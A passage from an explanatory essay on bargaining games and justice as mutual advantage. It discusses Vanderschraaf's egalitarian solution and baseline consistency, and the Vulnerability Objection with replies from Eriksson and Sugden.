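This remedy gives designers a reason to make their agents rigid, because a flexible agent always ends up adopting a rigid partner's principle. Suppose Beth's agent accepts either the highest total or equality, while Stan's accepts only equality. They will go to Stravinsky, and Stan gets 2 instead of 1. Stan's designer therefore has a reason to leave the highest total off the agent's list of principles, and Beth's has a reason to leave off equality. If both do so, the agents fail to coordinate again, like the stubborn players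 in an earlier section, except that each side can now describe its stubbornness as a principle.

The experiments were small, and the agents' task was easy because they knew each other's rewards and had short lists written by hand. Real negotiators can misrepresent how much they have at stake. They may also get their ideas of fairness from past conventions, as the groups in Binmore's experiment did, so people from groups with different past conventions might disagree in good faith about what is fair.

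### Vanderschraaf's case for equal gains

Peter Vanderschraaf, who helped to name conflictual coordination games, later argued that justice consists of conventions for solving them. His 2019 book, *Strategic Justice*, belongs to a tradition that understands justice as *mutual advantage*. On this view, people with partly conflicting interests accept restraints because each does better when everybody accepts them. They comply because they expect others to show them the same restraint in return, and to withdraw it from anyone who breaks the rules.

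This leaves too many candidates, since always going to Bach and always going to Stravinsky both qualify. To narrow the choice, Vanderschraaf adds a condition he calls *baseline consistency*, which allows only agreements that people would not have to renegotiate if the gains from cooperation grew or shrank (Eriksson 2022, *Sharing with the vulnerable?*). He uses it to defend the *egalitarian bargaining solution*, which gives everyone an equal gain over a baseline. His baseline is a situation in which everyone pursues their own interests without restraint.

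This example shows why growth matters. With the usual payoffs, a baseline of zero for both players, and a weighted coin that can produce any mixture of the two concerts, maximising the product of the gains and equalising the gains both lead to a fair coin and an average of 1.5 each. Then the Bach concerts improve, so Beth's payoff from them rises from 2 to 6, and nothing else changes.

| Principle | Share of evenings at Bach | Beth | Stan |
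|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 6 | 1 |
| Highest product (Nash) | 90% | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Equal gains | 17% | 1.83 | 1.83 |

Under Nash's criterion, Stan gets 1.1 instead of 1.5 because something has become better for Beth, so he would have good reason to demand a new agreement. If they gain equally, both benefit from the improvement and neither has reason to reopen the bargain.

However, equality here means that the players go to Bach less often after the concerts improve, and that Beth gets 3.67 points less than under Nash's solution so that Stan can get 0.73 more. The condition also doesn't lead to equality by itself, because a rule that always gave Beth twice Stan's gain would let both benefit from any growth. To rule it out, we must assume that neither player has a special claim, which is reasonable but is as much a moral assumption as a technical one.

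To judge whether gains are equal, Vanderschraaf also needs a common measure of the players' payoffs. Nash's criterion doesn't require one, and the players' choices alone don't provide one.

In response to Vanderschraaf, *Convention, correlation and consistency* (2021) supports his criticism of the standard arguments for Nash's solution but points to possible weaknesses in the arguments for the egalitarian one. Eriksson doubts that baseline consistency is morally neutral. Some theories hold that justice matters only for people below a certain level of welfare, so growth that lifts someone above that level could rightly change what others owe them. This objection is awkward for Vanderschraaf because he criticises rival theorists for building moral assumptions into their starting points.

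### What about people with little to offer?

Beth has a reason to compromise with Stan because she wants his company. If neither of them valued a third person's company, mutual advantage would give them no reason to consider that person's taste. The same problem arises on a much larger scale for people who are too ill or disabled to contribute as much as they need. Critics call this the *Vulnerability Objection* and argue that a theory that leaves such people with no claim on anyone else can't be a theory of justice.

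Vanderschraaf replies with a game in which people are sometimes productive, or "active", and sometimes inactive. In each round, people are paired at random, and one member of each pair is randomly made the provider, who produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other. An active recipient can reject the offer, which destroys the good, but an inactive recipient has no way to respond. A provider who gives nothing to an inactive recipient therefore faces no immediate penalty.

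The penalty is based on a record of past conduct. The rule is to offer half to innocent people and nothing to guilty ones. People become guilty by offering an innocent person less than half, and active recipients reject whatever the guilty offer. Sharing with inactive recipients can then be an equilibrium. Because people are sometimes inactive themselves, everyone does better under this rule than if providers shared only with active recipients. Even someone who always met inactive recipients when providing would benefit, as long as they were inactive more than about 29 per cent of the time.

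Eriksson accepts this result but thinks it misses the hardest case. Providers would do better still under a rule that shared with everyone except those who can never provide, because fewer people would divide the same goods. If people can tell who is permanently unable to contribute, self-interested people would favour that rule. The punishments don't change this, since suitable punishments can sustain almost any rule, and Vanderschraaf doesn't explain why self-interested people would set up these particular ones.

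One could say that everybody contributes something, perhaps by giving affection or obeying the law. Eriksson replies that a severely disabled person's claim to food should not depend on being lovable, and that self-interested people would give little in return for the good behaviour of someone who couldn't harm them anyway. Vanderschraaf requires contributions only from people who can make them. Eriksson finds this principle attractive, but considers it a moral one that Vanderschraaf has added to the theory.

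How damaging the criticism is depends on what the theory has to show. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that such a theory can't protect the vulnerable from the objection that it doesn't guarantee their protection. One example is enough to answer the first, and Vanderschraaf's game provides one. The game doesn't answer the second, because it also has equilibria that leave the vulnerable out.

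Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, argues that a rule can be a convention even if not everyone gains by it. He considers a group of workers who collect money for whoever is sick, as some British working-class communities did before the welfare state. Anyone who refuses to contribute loses the right to be helped until they contribute again. The group could extend the scheme to members who can never contribute by always treating them as if they had paid. If there are few enough of them, the extended rule is still a convention, and everyone who can pay has a reason to do so if the others follow the rule.

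Sugden denies that this makes the relationship mutually advantageous. Two farmers might help each other with the harvest out of self-interest, but self-interest wouldn't produce such an arrangement between a person who can give help and one who can't. He suggests that the workers include the vulnerable out of humanity, or because they extend a familiar rule from "everyone who is well should contribute" to "everyone who is well should contribute if they can". The same resentment of breaches that protects other conventions will then lead people to see following the extended rule as an obligation.

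This seems the better account of the hardest case. Expectations can sustain a convention that helps people who have nothing to offer in return, but self-interest doesn't explain why a group would choose it. Following Hume, Sugden sees little point in asking whether the resulting obligation is one of justice. The question matters more to Vanderschraaf, who wants to use mutual advantage to explain what justice is.
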